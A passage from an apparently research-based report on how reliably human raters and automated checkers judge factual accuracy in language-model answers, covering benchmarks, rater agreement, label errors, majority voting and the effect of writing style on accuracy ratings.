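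The reverse error, a false claim that had support in the record, was less common. One system wrote that inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year from 1915 to 1970, a figure it had found in someone's reading notes on *The Intelligent Investor*, a book about investing. The book gives about 2.5 per cent for that period and uses 3 per cent as an assumption about the future. Across all 18 systems, the auditor refuted 231 claims that had support in the record and about 1,270 that had none. Checking only for support would have missed about 15 per cent of the errors the auditor found. The real share could be higher, because the auditor was allowed to reuse material from the record when judging whether a claim was true.

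These figures come from financial questions, mostly in Chinese, and depend on an automated auditor's verdicts. When Zhou and colleagues had finance experts review a sample, the auditor agreed with them about 92 per cent of the time at each stage, roughly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

The benchmark also shows one way to combine accuracy with other qualities. An AI judge first scored each answer out of 100 against a list of criteria for that question. The researchers then deducted 3 points for an additional error that made little difference to the answer, 12 for one that weakened an important fact or explanation, and 25 for one that reversed the conclusion or broke a key calculation. An answer with an error of the last kind could score at most 60. With these deductions, the first-place system lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth.

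Where the deductions changed which of two answers scored higher, experts preferred the new order in 66 per cent of cases and the old one in 20 per cent. A flat deduction of 8 points per hallucination matched the experts' choice in only 55 per cent of these cases. This is consistent with NVIDIA's football rule, which also weighs errors by their effect. A separate accuracy check is therefore more useful if it records both whether there is an error and how much it matters.

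### Different raters for different qualities

In all the human rating systems discussed so far, the people who judged accuracy or support also expressed preferences. Google separated the two tasks further for its dialogue model LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) includes one set of instructions for crowdworkers who rated the quality of replies and another for those who rated groundedness. The same crowdworker could still do both tasks, but separate instructions let a company assign them to different people.

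Dividing the work this way lets the company give groundedness raters more time and training without slowing down everyone else. Because these raters never have to choose the answer they prefer, they also have less reason to let their liking for an answer affect their judgment of its facts.

Raters also judged accuracy outside the groundedness task. Google told quality raters to use common sense and to mark a reply as not making sense if anything seemed off, including if it was "factually wrong". The safety labels also had a category for misinformation, which covered 1,260 of 48,348 replies, or 2.6 per cent. Raters therefore had more than one chance to catch an obvious error. Quality raters relying on common sense would probably miss a wrong year for the Suez Canal, so the groundedness raters would have to catch it. The overlap also makes the quality score harder to interpret, because a low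 score may mean that the reply was confusing or that it was wrong.

LaMDA has also been replaced. It powered Bard at its launch in 2023, but Google soon moved Bard to newer models. Google doesn't seem to have fully kept the division of labour after that, since Bard's contractors judged both helpfulness and accuracy.

### Checking only the questions that need facts

Some prompts don't need fact-checking, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that first sorts prompts by whether they need a factual answer. The researchers, from Meta and two universities, applied it to Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that newer versions have since replaced. During training, a language model sorted the prompts and software checked the facts, without any human fact-checking.

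The method has two steps. First, the model learns from example answers, which people write for prompts that don't need facts and the model itself writes, before this training, for factual prompts. In the second step, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores how well each one follows the instructions. The best and worst answers form a preference pair. For factual prompts, software also splits each answer into claims, looks for evidence and calculates the share that is correct. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form a second pair, based on accuracy, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instructions. The model then trains on both kinds of pair.

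In a pilot study with a smaller model, the researchers used retrieved documents to generate biographies that were more accurate than the model's own. The model was less accurate after training on these than after training on its own biographies. Its FActScore, the share of claims that the evidence supports, was 35.7 per cent, compared with 37.9. In a further test with preference pairs, the score fell to 23.5 per cent when the researchers used the more accurate biographies as winners and the model's own as losers. It reached 41.6 per cent when they chose both winners and losers from the model's own biographies by FActScore. They think the more accurate biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on them taught it to make claims beyond what it had learned. If so, a fact-checker's verdicts may help more in choosing between a model's own answers than in supplying corrected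 text.

The main results for Llama 2 70B are below. The win rate is how often an automated judge preferred a model's answers to those of the baseline, a model trained only on ordinary preference pairs.

| Training | Win rate | FActScore on biographies | Correct and incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs (baseline) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 and 35.0 |
| Factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 and 23.9 |
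| Both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 and 30.3 |
| Both kinds of pair and the model's own factual examples (FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 and 28.5 |

Training on factuality pairs alone made answers more accurate but less helpful. The full method improved accuracy without lowering the win rate. Its biographies also contained more correct claims than the baseline's, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. But more than half of the claims were still wrong as measured by FActScore, on which the original model had scored 53.1 per cent with a few examples and no further training. FActScore also works much like the software that supplied the factuality signal, so it may overstate the method's benefit.

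Sorting the prompts mainly protected helpfulness. Without sorting, the win rate of the version trained on both kinds of pair fell from 51.7 to 46.8 per cent, though its FActScore rose slightly, from 44.9 to 46.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues also tried sorting individual sentences so that the software would skip phrases such as "Of course", but FActScore dropped to 42.9 per cent, probably because this sorting was unreliable.

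Keeping the two signals separate until the last step mattered less. When the researchers chose pairs by the sum of the instruction-following and factuality scores, the win rate was 50.1 per cent and FActScore was 45.1 per cent, close to the results for separate pairs. In this experiment, at least, a developer could combine the signals late and lose little, as long as the facts had been checked first.

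### The five designs side by side

| Design and example | Who checks | Against what | When | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score on one form (HelpSteer3-Preference) | The annotator who also picks the better answer | Own knowledge and an optional web search | Just before choosing | Errors that nobody looks up, or that only one annotator notices |
| Marked errors (Fine-Grained RLHF) | An annotator from the group that also gives preferences | Passages supplied with the question | In a separate task | Errors in the passages |
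| Quoted evidence (WebGPT, GopherCite, Sparrow) | The annotator, after software confirms the quotation in GopherCite's case | Sources the model chose | Before or during the rating | Errors copied from a source, and evidence the model left out |
| Separate rating tasks (LaMDA) | Groundedness raters, with quality and safety raters catching some errors | Outside sources for groundedness, common sense for quality | In separate tasks | Errors in the sources, and subtle errors in replies that only quality raters see |
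| Sorted prompts (FLAME) | Software | Retrieved documents | After the model writes its answers and before it trains on them | False claims in answers to prompts sorted as non-factual, and the software's own mistakes |

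## How often do people misjudge whether a statement is true?

Most of these designs depend on people to decide whether a claim is true or whether a source supports it. Researchers who have tested such decisions report error rates of about 10 to 40 per cent. The rate depends on who checks the claims, how hard the claims are and how many are false.

### What the measures count

Researchers measure a rater's accuracy as the share of verdicts that match the gold labels, which are the verdicts the researchers treat as correct. This measure doesn't distinguish between two mistakes that affect training differently. When a rater passes a false claim (false acceptance), the model isn't penalised for its error. When a rater marks a true claim as false (false rejection), the model is penalised for being right.

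Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims, 10 of them false. A rater who accepts every claim has an accuracy of 90 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent. A more careful rater rejects 8 of the 10 false claims but also 9 of the 90 true ones. This lowers the false acceptance rate to 20 per cent, but accuracy also falls slightly, to 89 per cent.

Studies without gold labels usually report how often raters agree. Raters often agree by luck when most claims are true: two people who each reject 10 claims at random will agree on about 82 of the 100. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

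κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agree perfectly. If they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, agreeing 90 per cent of the time gives a kappa of only 0.44. In *LUQ* (2024), three computer science graduates who judged the factuality of 50 model-written passages reached a kappa of 0.79. However, no measure of agreement can detect a mistake that all the raters make.

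### Freelancers checking biographies against Wikipedia

For their FActScore measure, Min and colleagues had two freelancers check each biography in a tenth of the set. The freelancers marked every claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. They agreed on 96 per cent of the labels for InstructGPT, 90 per cent for ChatGPT and 88 per cent for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. If both freelancers used the three labels in the same proportions as raters did across the whole dataset, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

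This agreement is high, but the task was among the easiest kinds of fact-checking. Biographies state definite facts, other workers had already split each one into claims, and everyone used the same source.

In their review of 30 rejected claims, all written by PerplexityAI, the researchers also found three wrong labels, usually because the evidence was on a different page. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a member of its staff, but the article on Arbore does not mention the paper. A checker can confirm a true claim with one sentence, but may have to read a whole article, or several, before concluding that no such sentence exists. The review covered only rejected claims, so it could not show how many false claims the freelancers had accepted.

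*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* reports lower agreement from a similar procedure. Three freelancers with fact-checking experience agreed on 74 to 85 per cent of the labels, depending on the model. They also had to work out how many people each paragraph described. They spent three to five minutes on a paragraph with an average of 21 claims, which leaves 9 to 14 seconds per claim.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

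The most demanding test of human fact-checkers is in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which studied reports by "deep research" systems, AI tools that search the web and write long, referenced answers. The checkers were PhD students in fields such as public health, education and control theory, each with at least one first-author publication in the area. They wrote the research questions themselves and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They earned about $30 an hour on average and had to pass a hidden test to receive full payment.

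The researchers mixed in test claims with known answers, which made up 25 per cent of the items. Some were true claims that a language model and then a researcher had checked against the cited source. The researchers made the others by changing sentences from reports to make them wrong. They aimed for four altered claims to every true one, and the final test set contains 120 altered claims and 23 true ones.

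Working alone, the specialists got 60.8 per cent of these 143 claims right, although they reported high confidence in their verdicts. When the researchers later showed them the answer key, the specialists accepted 99.3 per cent of its answers, so errors in the key do not explain the low score.

This score is hard to interpret because a person who marked every claim as unsupported, without reading any, would have scored 84 per cent (or 80 per cent at the planned ratio of four to one). These figures assume only two possible verdicts, supported and unsupported, but the specialists chose between "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory". Huang and colleagues merge the last two when they compare automated checkers, but they do not spell out whether they did the same for the specialists' test. If a verdict had to match exactly, some specialists may have lost points for marking a claim as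 inconclusive when the answer key listed it as contradictory, even though they had noticed a problem.

The specialists gave 56 wrong verdicts, of which at most 23 could have been on true claims. They therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims as true, or 28 to 47 per cent, and most of their errors were false acceptances.

Specialists may misjudge far fewer than four claims in ten when they read an ordinary report. Among the test-set claims that the researchers had not altered, 27 per cent were unsupported. On that mix, a specialist who passes 47 per cent of false claims and rejects no true ones would be right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for rejecting everything. The reader would still have a problem, because about 15 per cent of the claims the specialist approved would be false.

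### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Huang and colleagues based their alterations on mistakes they had seen in real reports. One alteration swapped two citations, so that each study got credit for the other's finding. Another changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third changed a sentence about language learners so that persistence was the "primary factor" behind good listening scores instead of "among the factors".

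Some of the systems' own errors are similar to the planted ones. One report credited a trial with a finding that was not in the cited source. Another claimed that positive emotions went with higher engagement and negative ones with less participation, but the study it cited had not separated the two kinds of emotion. The systems also made vaguer errors, such as calling a technique the "most promising" in its field, which the specialist marked as inconclusive. The planted errors had to be clear enough for the researchers to be sure they were wrong. In two of the three published examples, the altered sentence is also missing the link to its source, which would make it slower to check.

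These differences could make natural errors easier or harder to catch, and the test cannot show which. The gold labels for the natural claims are the specialists' own final verdicts, so they cannot provide an independent measure of the specialists' accuracy.

### Auditing a machine's verdicts

The specialists did much better when they could compare their verdicts with those of an automated checker. In this procedure, which Huang and colleagues call Audit-then-Score, the checker gives a verdict and reasons for each claim. When its verdict differs from the current label, the specialist looks at the evidence on both sides and changes the label only if the checker's case is stronger. The specialists did this three times, with a better checker in each round. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 per cent to 80.4, then 85.3 and then 90.9 per cent.

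The published percentages for the first audit convert into the following counts.

| Before the audit | Claims | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, machine right | 40 | Specialist corrected 32 and stayed wrong on 8 |
| Specialist right, machine wrong | 23 | Specialist stood firm on 19 and gave in on 4 |
| Both right | 64 | No change |
| Both wrong | 16 | No change |

The machine alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims (73 per cent), so the specialists ended up more accurate than either they or the machine had been alone. They were evidently better at choosing between two sets of evidence than at finding evidence themselves. The procedure had no effect on the 16 claims that both had misjudged, because only a disagreement triggers an audit.

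The study had no comparison group that rechecked its verdicts without a machine, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look or from knowing which claims to recheck. The final score is only 7 points above the score from rejecting every claim. But the specialists ended with only 13 mistakes, so they accepted at most 11 per cent of the altered claims.

The specialists spent 65.5 per cent of their time on the original, unaided round of checking and 34.5 per cent on the three audits together, because the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. The researchers calculated that accuracy after three audits would still have reached 85.3 per cent if the specialists had audited only a random half of the disputes.

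### When the gold labels are wrong

People also make most gold labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each example pairs a statement with a document and is labelled by whether the document supports the statement, so this is a test of groundedness. They had already removed about 42 per cent of their initial collection because the statements were too unclear to verify. For instance, it is unclear what "this" refers to in "This is not considered overpopulation".

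Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so four language models judged the statements first. The researchers kept the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three AI judges all approved. Two researchers then reviewed each case, which took about four minutes. At first they agreed on only 52.4 per cent of the cases. After a further review, they concluded that the human label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. By their count, 6.7 per cent of all 1,749 examples were mislabelled and 9.1 per cent were ambiguous.

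Most of the wrong labels were false rejections. The corrected collection contains more supported statements than the original, even though the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. Huang and colleagues' specialists mostly did the opposite. The method could still miss errors, because nobody reviewed a label if all four models shared the human rater's mistake.

Even careful raters can disagree about ambiguous cases. In one, a news article refers to a football team as "United" and the statement calls it the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A rater who knows the nickname would pass the statement, while one who doesn't might reject it. People can also disagree about what kind of mistake something is. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two members of the research team reviewed 178 peer-review comments that experts had judged incorrect, and labelled each mistake as factual, a matter of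 judgement or unclear. They chose different labels for 38 of them, or 21 per cent.

Huang and colleagues cite four papers, by Xie, Nahum, Glockner, Thibault and their colleagues, as evidence of noisy or inconsistent labels. They also tested their automated checker on samples from three other datasets and reviewed cases where it disagreed with the labels.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | What the reviews found |
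|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | 29 | In 12, the supplied evidence did not justify the label. Of the other 17, reviewers backed the checker in 4 and the label in 6, and could not settle 7 |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 200 | 90 | 14 sentences contained nothing to check. In a blind review of 30 others, experts backed the checker in 28 |
| Factcheck-Bench (general answers) | 200 | 36 | 32 probably came from wrong labels or unclear claims |

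SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The underlying study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it reported roughly double the odds of breast cancer for carriers of a rare mutation, with wide uncertainty. Another claim labeled as supported, that drugs for attention deficit disorder do not raise the risk of serious heart problems, had become outdated. It matches a 2011 study, but newer research with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

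The ExpertQA result is startling, but it calls for caution. The dataset gives no reasons for its labels, so the reviewers could not see why the original annotators chose them. The reviewers could also use language models, which may have biased them towards the machine's answer. For Factcheck-Bench, the reviewers were the researchers who built the checker.

Wrong labels distort measured accuracy. If 7 per cent of gold labels are wrong, a perfect rater scores 93 per cent, and a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time scores about 84. Rankings can change too. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a specialised checker, fell from second to fifth place among nine. They sampled about 100 examples from each of 11 datasets in the LLM-AggreFact collection and found between 7 and 14 ambiguous ones in every sample. *Verify with Caution* (2025),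 a study of automated checkers, explicitly assumes that the labels in this collection are highly accurate and have little ambiguity.

### Crowdworkers give statements too much credit

Mistakes matter less if they cancel out across many raters, but some tend in the same direction. In 2022, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues looked for such systematic mistakes among American crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*. The workers judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, after exploring an older dataset.

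With all ratings converted to −1 for false, 0 for in between and 1 for true, the workers rated statements 0.33 higher on average than the professionals did. Workers who liked a politician more tended to give that politician's statements higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.25. More confident workers also tended to make larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.20, so confidence is a poor guide to any one person's accuracy. Agreement between workers was low.

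The researchers also hypothesized that workers would go easier on statements from their own party and that people who did better on a reasoning test would be more accurate, but they found no evidence for either. Workers with a stronger belief in science made slightly larger errors, the opposite of what they had expected.

Draws and colleagues studied politicians' statements, but feelings about a politician don't come into rating a chatbot's answer about the Suez Canal. The general tendency to overrate how true statements are is more relevant. If annotators share this tendency, adding more of them will not remove it. However, the workers' average ratings rose with the professionals' ratings, so even a biased crowd can help to rank statements by accuracy.

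### Why five raters are not much better than one

A company that doubts its raters can ask several to judge the same claim and take the majority verdict. Suppose five raters are each right 75 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

The three terms, about 26, 40 and 24 per cent, are the chances that exactly three, four or five raters are right. Added together, they show that a majority of five mediocre raters would be right about 90 per cent of the time, as often as one very good rater.

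Real raters gain less. In a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that individual raters were right about 75.1 per cent of sentences from a Google chatbot. A majority vote with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right about 80.6 per cent. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same group of raters, without explaining the difference. Both figures fall short of 90.)

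The formula fails because raters tend to get the same claims wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of claims are easy, and each rater judges 90 per cent of them correctly. The other 30 per cent are hard, perhaps because they sound plausible and the evidence is difficult to find, and each rater judges only 40 per cent of them correctly. Average accuracy is still 75 per cent, but voting now has a very different effect.

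| Number of raters | All claims equally hard | Easy and hard claims mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 79% |
| 11 | 97% | 77% |
| A very large number | Almost 100% | 70% |

These invented figures illustrate the mechanism. Voting corrects nearly all the mistakes on easy claims but makes errors on hard claims more common, because the majority is usually wrong about them. After a few raters, the losses outweigh the gains. With a very large number of raters, the vote gets every easy claim right and every hard one wrong, which makes it less accurate overall than asking one person.

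Errors in the gold labels can also lower the measured gain. In the DeepMind study, each gold label was the majority verdict of three trained raters. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and considered them very accurate, but they did not publish an error rate.

A vote can overrule the only annotator who looked something up, as NVIDIA's filter for preference ratings can. An alternative is to reject a claim if any annotator objects. Five independent annotators who each catch half of the false claims would together catch 97 per cent. But if each also rejects 5 per cent of true claims, the group would reject 23 per cent of them. Requiring annotators to give evidence for their objections, and having someone else assess it, should reduce those false rejections. Huang and colleagues' specialists did something similar with the machine's verdicts.

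### What expertise, time and extra ratings buy

Expertise helps a checker understand a claim and weigh the evidence, but only within a narrow area. In a pilot study for *DeepFact*, annotators with PhD-level knowledge of one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. Senior academics often noticed fewer details than current PhD students. Adding a second specialist helped less than the researchers had hoped, because people slightly outside their own field tended to defer to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

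The time that checkers spend varies enormously.

| Checkers | Time per claim or case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | 9 to 14 seconds | 74 to 85 per cent agreement |
| Crowdworkers, Draws and colleagues | About 90 seconds, going by their pay | Low agreement, and ratings too generous |
| Researchers, Seo and colleagues | About 4 minutes | 52 per cent agreement at first, on disputed cases only |
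| Specialists, Huang and colleagues | At least 25 minutes over all rounds | 61 per cent accuracy alone, 91 per cent after audits |

The slowest checkers did not get the best results at first, but they also had the hardest claims, so the table cannot show how much extra time helps. The DeepMind study comes closer to comparing results on the same material. Its raters improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent in a later round, but by then they had more practice and were rating about half as many sentences an hour, and either could explain the gain. Working for longer can also hurt, since Huang and colleagues saw annotators' attention fade as they worked through a long report.

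Extra ratings are good value for catching careless mistakes, and three raters provide most of the benefit of voting when claims vary in difficulty. For claims that most raters get wrong, the money is better spent on finding new evidence and paying a specialist to judge it.

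## Does writing style distort accuracy ratings?

Raters can misjudge a claim because the evidence is hard to find, but an answer's style can also mislead them. That may be why NVIDIA's raters gave closely matching scores for correctness and helpfulness. Researchers can test for this by changing an answer's style and seeing whether its accuracy ratings change too. The two main experiments that did so, both from 2023, found signs that style affects accuracy ratings. In one of them, one group marked errors and another gave the overall scores, so it also bears directly on whether separate teams should check facts.

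### How much a factual error lowers the overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by testing what a single overall score captures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest came from the original datasets.

One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

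The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the request had a much smaller effect. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in less than 1 per cent of texts.

Factual mistakes may have counted for so little because the people giving overall scores didn't notice them, since nobody had told them to check facts, or noticed and didn't mind. The other group, which marked the mistakes, may also have marked the wrong texts. Their agreement on factual mistakes was 0.64, compared with 0.94 on refusals, on a scale that corrects for chance as kappa does. Unreliable marks make mistakes seem to affect overall scores less than they do. The result therefore shows that overall scores contain little information about factual mistakes, but it doesn't show how much raters care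 about truth.

Hosking and colleagues also included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These should score badly for relevance but not for factuality. The statement that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 is just as accurate under a question about baking bread. Raters had instructions to judge factuality regardless of the request, but they still marked factual mistakes and self-contradictions more often in the misplaced texts. They did not mark repetition or refusals more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decide whether a response is good or bad, and that this impression affects how they judge individual errors.

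### Raters miss more errors in confident answers

The second experiment varied the style deliberately. Five models wrote 1,500 texts, some with no instruction about style and others with a hidden instruction to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. A separate group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and complex the texts were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

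A style instruction can also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 texts themselves and used their own verdicts as the reference. The table leaves out refusals, which made up 3.5 per cent of ordinary texts and 24 per cent of cautious ones.

| Style | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
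| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts and the most in the cautious ones, whereas the researchers found the fewest in the cautious texts and about twice as many in the assertive ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 9 per cent of the faulty assertive texts, 21 per cent of the faulty texts with no style instruction and 57 per cent of the faulty cautious texts. These shares are approximate because the researchers checked only some of the texts that the crowdworkers rated.

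In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers' error rates hardly varied with the complexity of the language, and the workers underestimated errors more in simple texts than in complex ones. The researchers had expected complex language to mislead raters too, since it can make a writer seem knowledgeable.

The researchers' own figures come from small samples. The percentages match 6 faulty texts out of 48 for the cautious style, 12 out of 59 with no instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive style. These samples are too small to show that assertive texts contain more errors than ordinary ones, but they do show that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

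Length may explain part of the difference between styles. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so raters had fewer statements to check and could spend longer on each. Raters may also have mistaken some hedged statements in these texts for errors.

### Different raters, same bias

Hosking and colleagues let each crowdworker do only one type of rating, so the people who marked factual errors were separate from those who gave the independent overall scores, as in a split arrangement. Style still affected the judgement of those who marked errors. Moving the work to other people does not remove the bias by itself, because the new raters read the same text. In the Suez example, a colleague who receives answer A reads the same fluent sentence about November 1867 as the annotator who preferred that answer.

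This was an imperfect test of a split arrangement, because the people marking factual errors also looked for six other kinds of error on the same form and then gave their own quality score. Someone who only checked facts might be less affected by style.

Those extra quality scores also support having the same people check facts and rate answers. They correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than scores from people who had not looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors makes raters give them more weight. If so, a company that moves fact-checking to a separate team loses this benefit unless it shows the team's findings to the people choosing between answers. But the correlation could also arise because a rater who dislikes a text both marks more errors and gives it a low score.

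### Longer answers seem more accurate

The second 2023 study, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji), controlled the errors as well as the style. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and others contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers reviewed the answers and edited any that didn't fit.

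Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The 377 crowdworkers, all in the United States, compared answers in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 comparisons and took about two minutes on each. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but were not specialists in the subjects.

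Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They first asked which answer was better overall, then ran a version with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language.

| Answer | Overall, crowdworkers | Overall, experts | Accuracy, crowdworkers | Accuracy, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1056 | 1180 |
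| Short and correct | 970 | 1029 | 963 | 1040 |
| Short, with several major factual errors | 937 | 832 | 955 | 787 |

The crowdworkers rated short correct answers only slightly higher for accuracy than short answers with major errors, at 963 and 955. With an 8-point lead, the correct answer would win about 51 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The experts rated the correct answer 253 points higher, which corresponds to a win rate of about 81 per cent.

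Asking about accuracy separately did not help the crowdworkers. The correct short answer led by 33 points when they judged overall quality, but by only 8 when they judged accuracy. A separate box on the form, like the one NVIDIA uses, evidently does not make people check facts. The near-tie shows that crowdworkers could not tell correct answers from false ones, or did not try, rather than that they liked false answers. Random choices would also push all the ratings towards the starting value of 1000.

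The effect of length is harder to attribute to careless clicking. Neither the long nor the short correct answer contained errors, so raters judging accuracy alone should have scored them equally. Yet the long version led by 93 points among crowdworkers and 140 among experts, equivalent to winning about 63 and 69 per cent of comparisons. The experts were much better at spotting false answers, but they too seem to have treated detail as a sign of accuracy. Some raters may have counted completeness as part of accuracy, as NVIDIA's definition of correctness does, although Wu and Aji defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency.

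The expert ratings are less certain than the crowdworkers' because 200 comparisons is a small sample for twelve versions. Wu and Aji still advise caution in using crowdworkers to evaluate language models, and they recommend rating accuracy separately from other qualities. Their results support the first recommendation more clearly than the second, because separate ratings helped GPT-4 as a judge but didn't help the crowdworkers.

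### Were the raters just badly equipped?

One objection is that these crowdworkers had neither the training nor the time to check facts. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for each pair of texts marked for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. The typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two texts and checking both texts for several kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues think that carefully chosen, trained and motivated annotators could reduce the problems they found.

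Other results suggest that better raters would help. Wu and Aji's experts clearly outperformed their crowdworkers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, trained in-house annotators matched a more experienced team's labels 91 per cent of the time on average, and more than 84 per cent for every quality they rated. However, both teams used the same guidelines and could have shared the same biases, and the comparison did not test whether style affected their labels.

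The objection has limits. Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to use Wikipedia or Google, so these raters could check facts. They did not even need to search to see whether a summary misrepresented a news article, because the article was in the prompt. Yet crowdworkers found this kind of error in 2.6 per cent of assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 19.3 per cent. For cautious texts the figures were 8.5 and 14.6 per cent. Readers also did not need specialist knowledge to doubt the advice about Floga.

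Inattention is not a full explanation either. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters read closely enough to notice when a text answered the wrong question, and they scored it lower than the other text in the pair more than 97 per cent of the time.

The working conditions also resemble those of some commercial rating jobs, such as the three-minute tasks Google's Bard contractors did in 2023. The results may therefore apply fairly well to that kind of work, but much less to a specialist who spends half an hour on a claim.

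Lack of training can explain why raters miss errors in general, but not why they missed more in confident texts than in cautious ones, since the same pool of raters judged both under the same conditions. Tired or hurried people may rely more on tone, in which case training and time would reduce this difference too. Neither study tested professional fact-checkers on texts in different styles, so the size of the bias among them is unknown. The objection is a good reason not to apply the crowdworkers' error rates to professionals, though it gives little reason to assume that style doesn't affect professionals' ratings.

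### Newer evidence is mixed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, but most measure preferences or trust rather than repeating the 2023 experiments. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from a public website where people compared answers from two chatbots that could search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. The link with length was weaker for simple factual questions (a coefficient of 0.156) than across all questions (0.334).

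For about 800 conversations, software checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The number of claims with supporting citations and the number with irrelevant citations were both associated with winning, with similar coefficients (0.285 and 0.273). This suggests that voters treat citations as a sign of credibility without opening them. But these are correlations, and the voters were members of the public choosing the answer they preferred, with no duty to check it.

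Researchers judging scientific answers behave differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each additional standard deviation in its number of citations relative to the other answer (a standard deviation reflects how much such differences usually vary). The same increase in the spread of its sources raised its chance by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect.

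In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training also preferred fewer but more varied citations. So not all annotators prefer long answers full of references. The preference may depend on expertise, access to the sources or the kind of question, and these datasets cannot separate the three. Hou and colleagues also accounted separately for content that appeared in only one of the answers, and this adjustment may have captured some of the preference for longer answers.

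The most assertive wording is not always the most persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge statements before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also changed how sure people were of their views, but led fewer of them to switch sides. However, the study measured changes in belief, and an annotator can miss an error without changing their mind.

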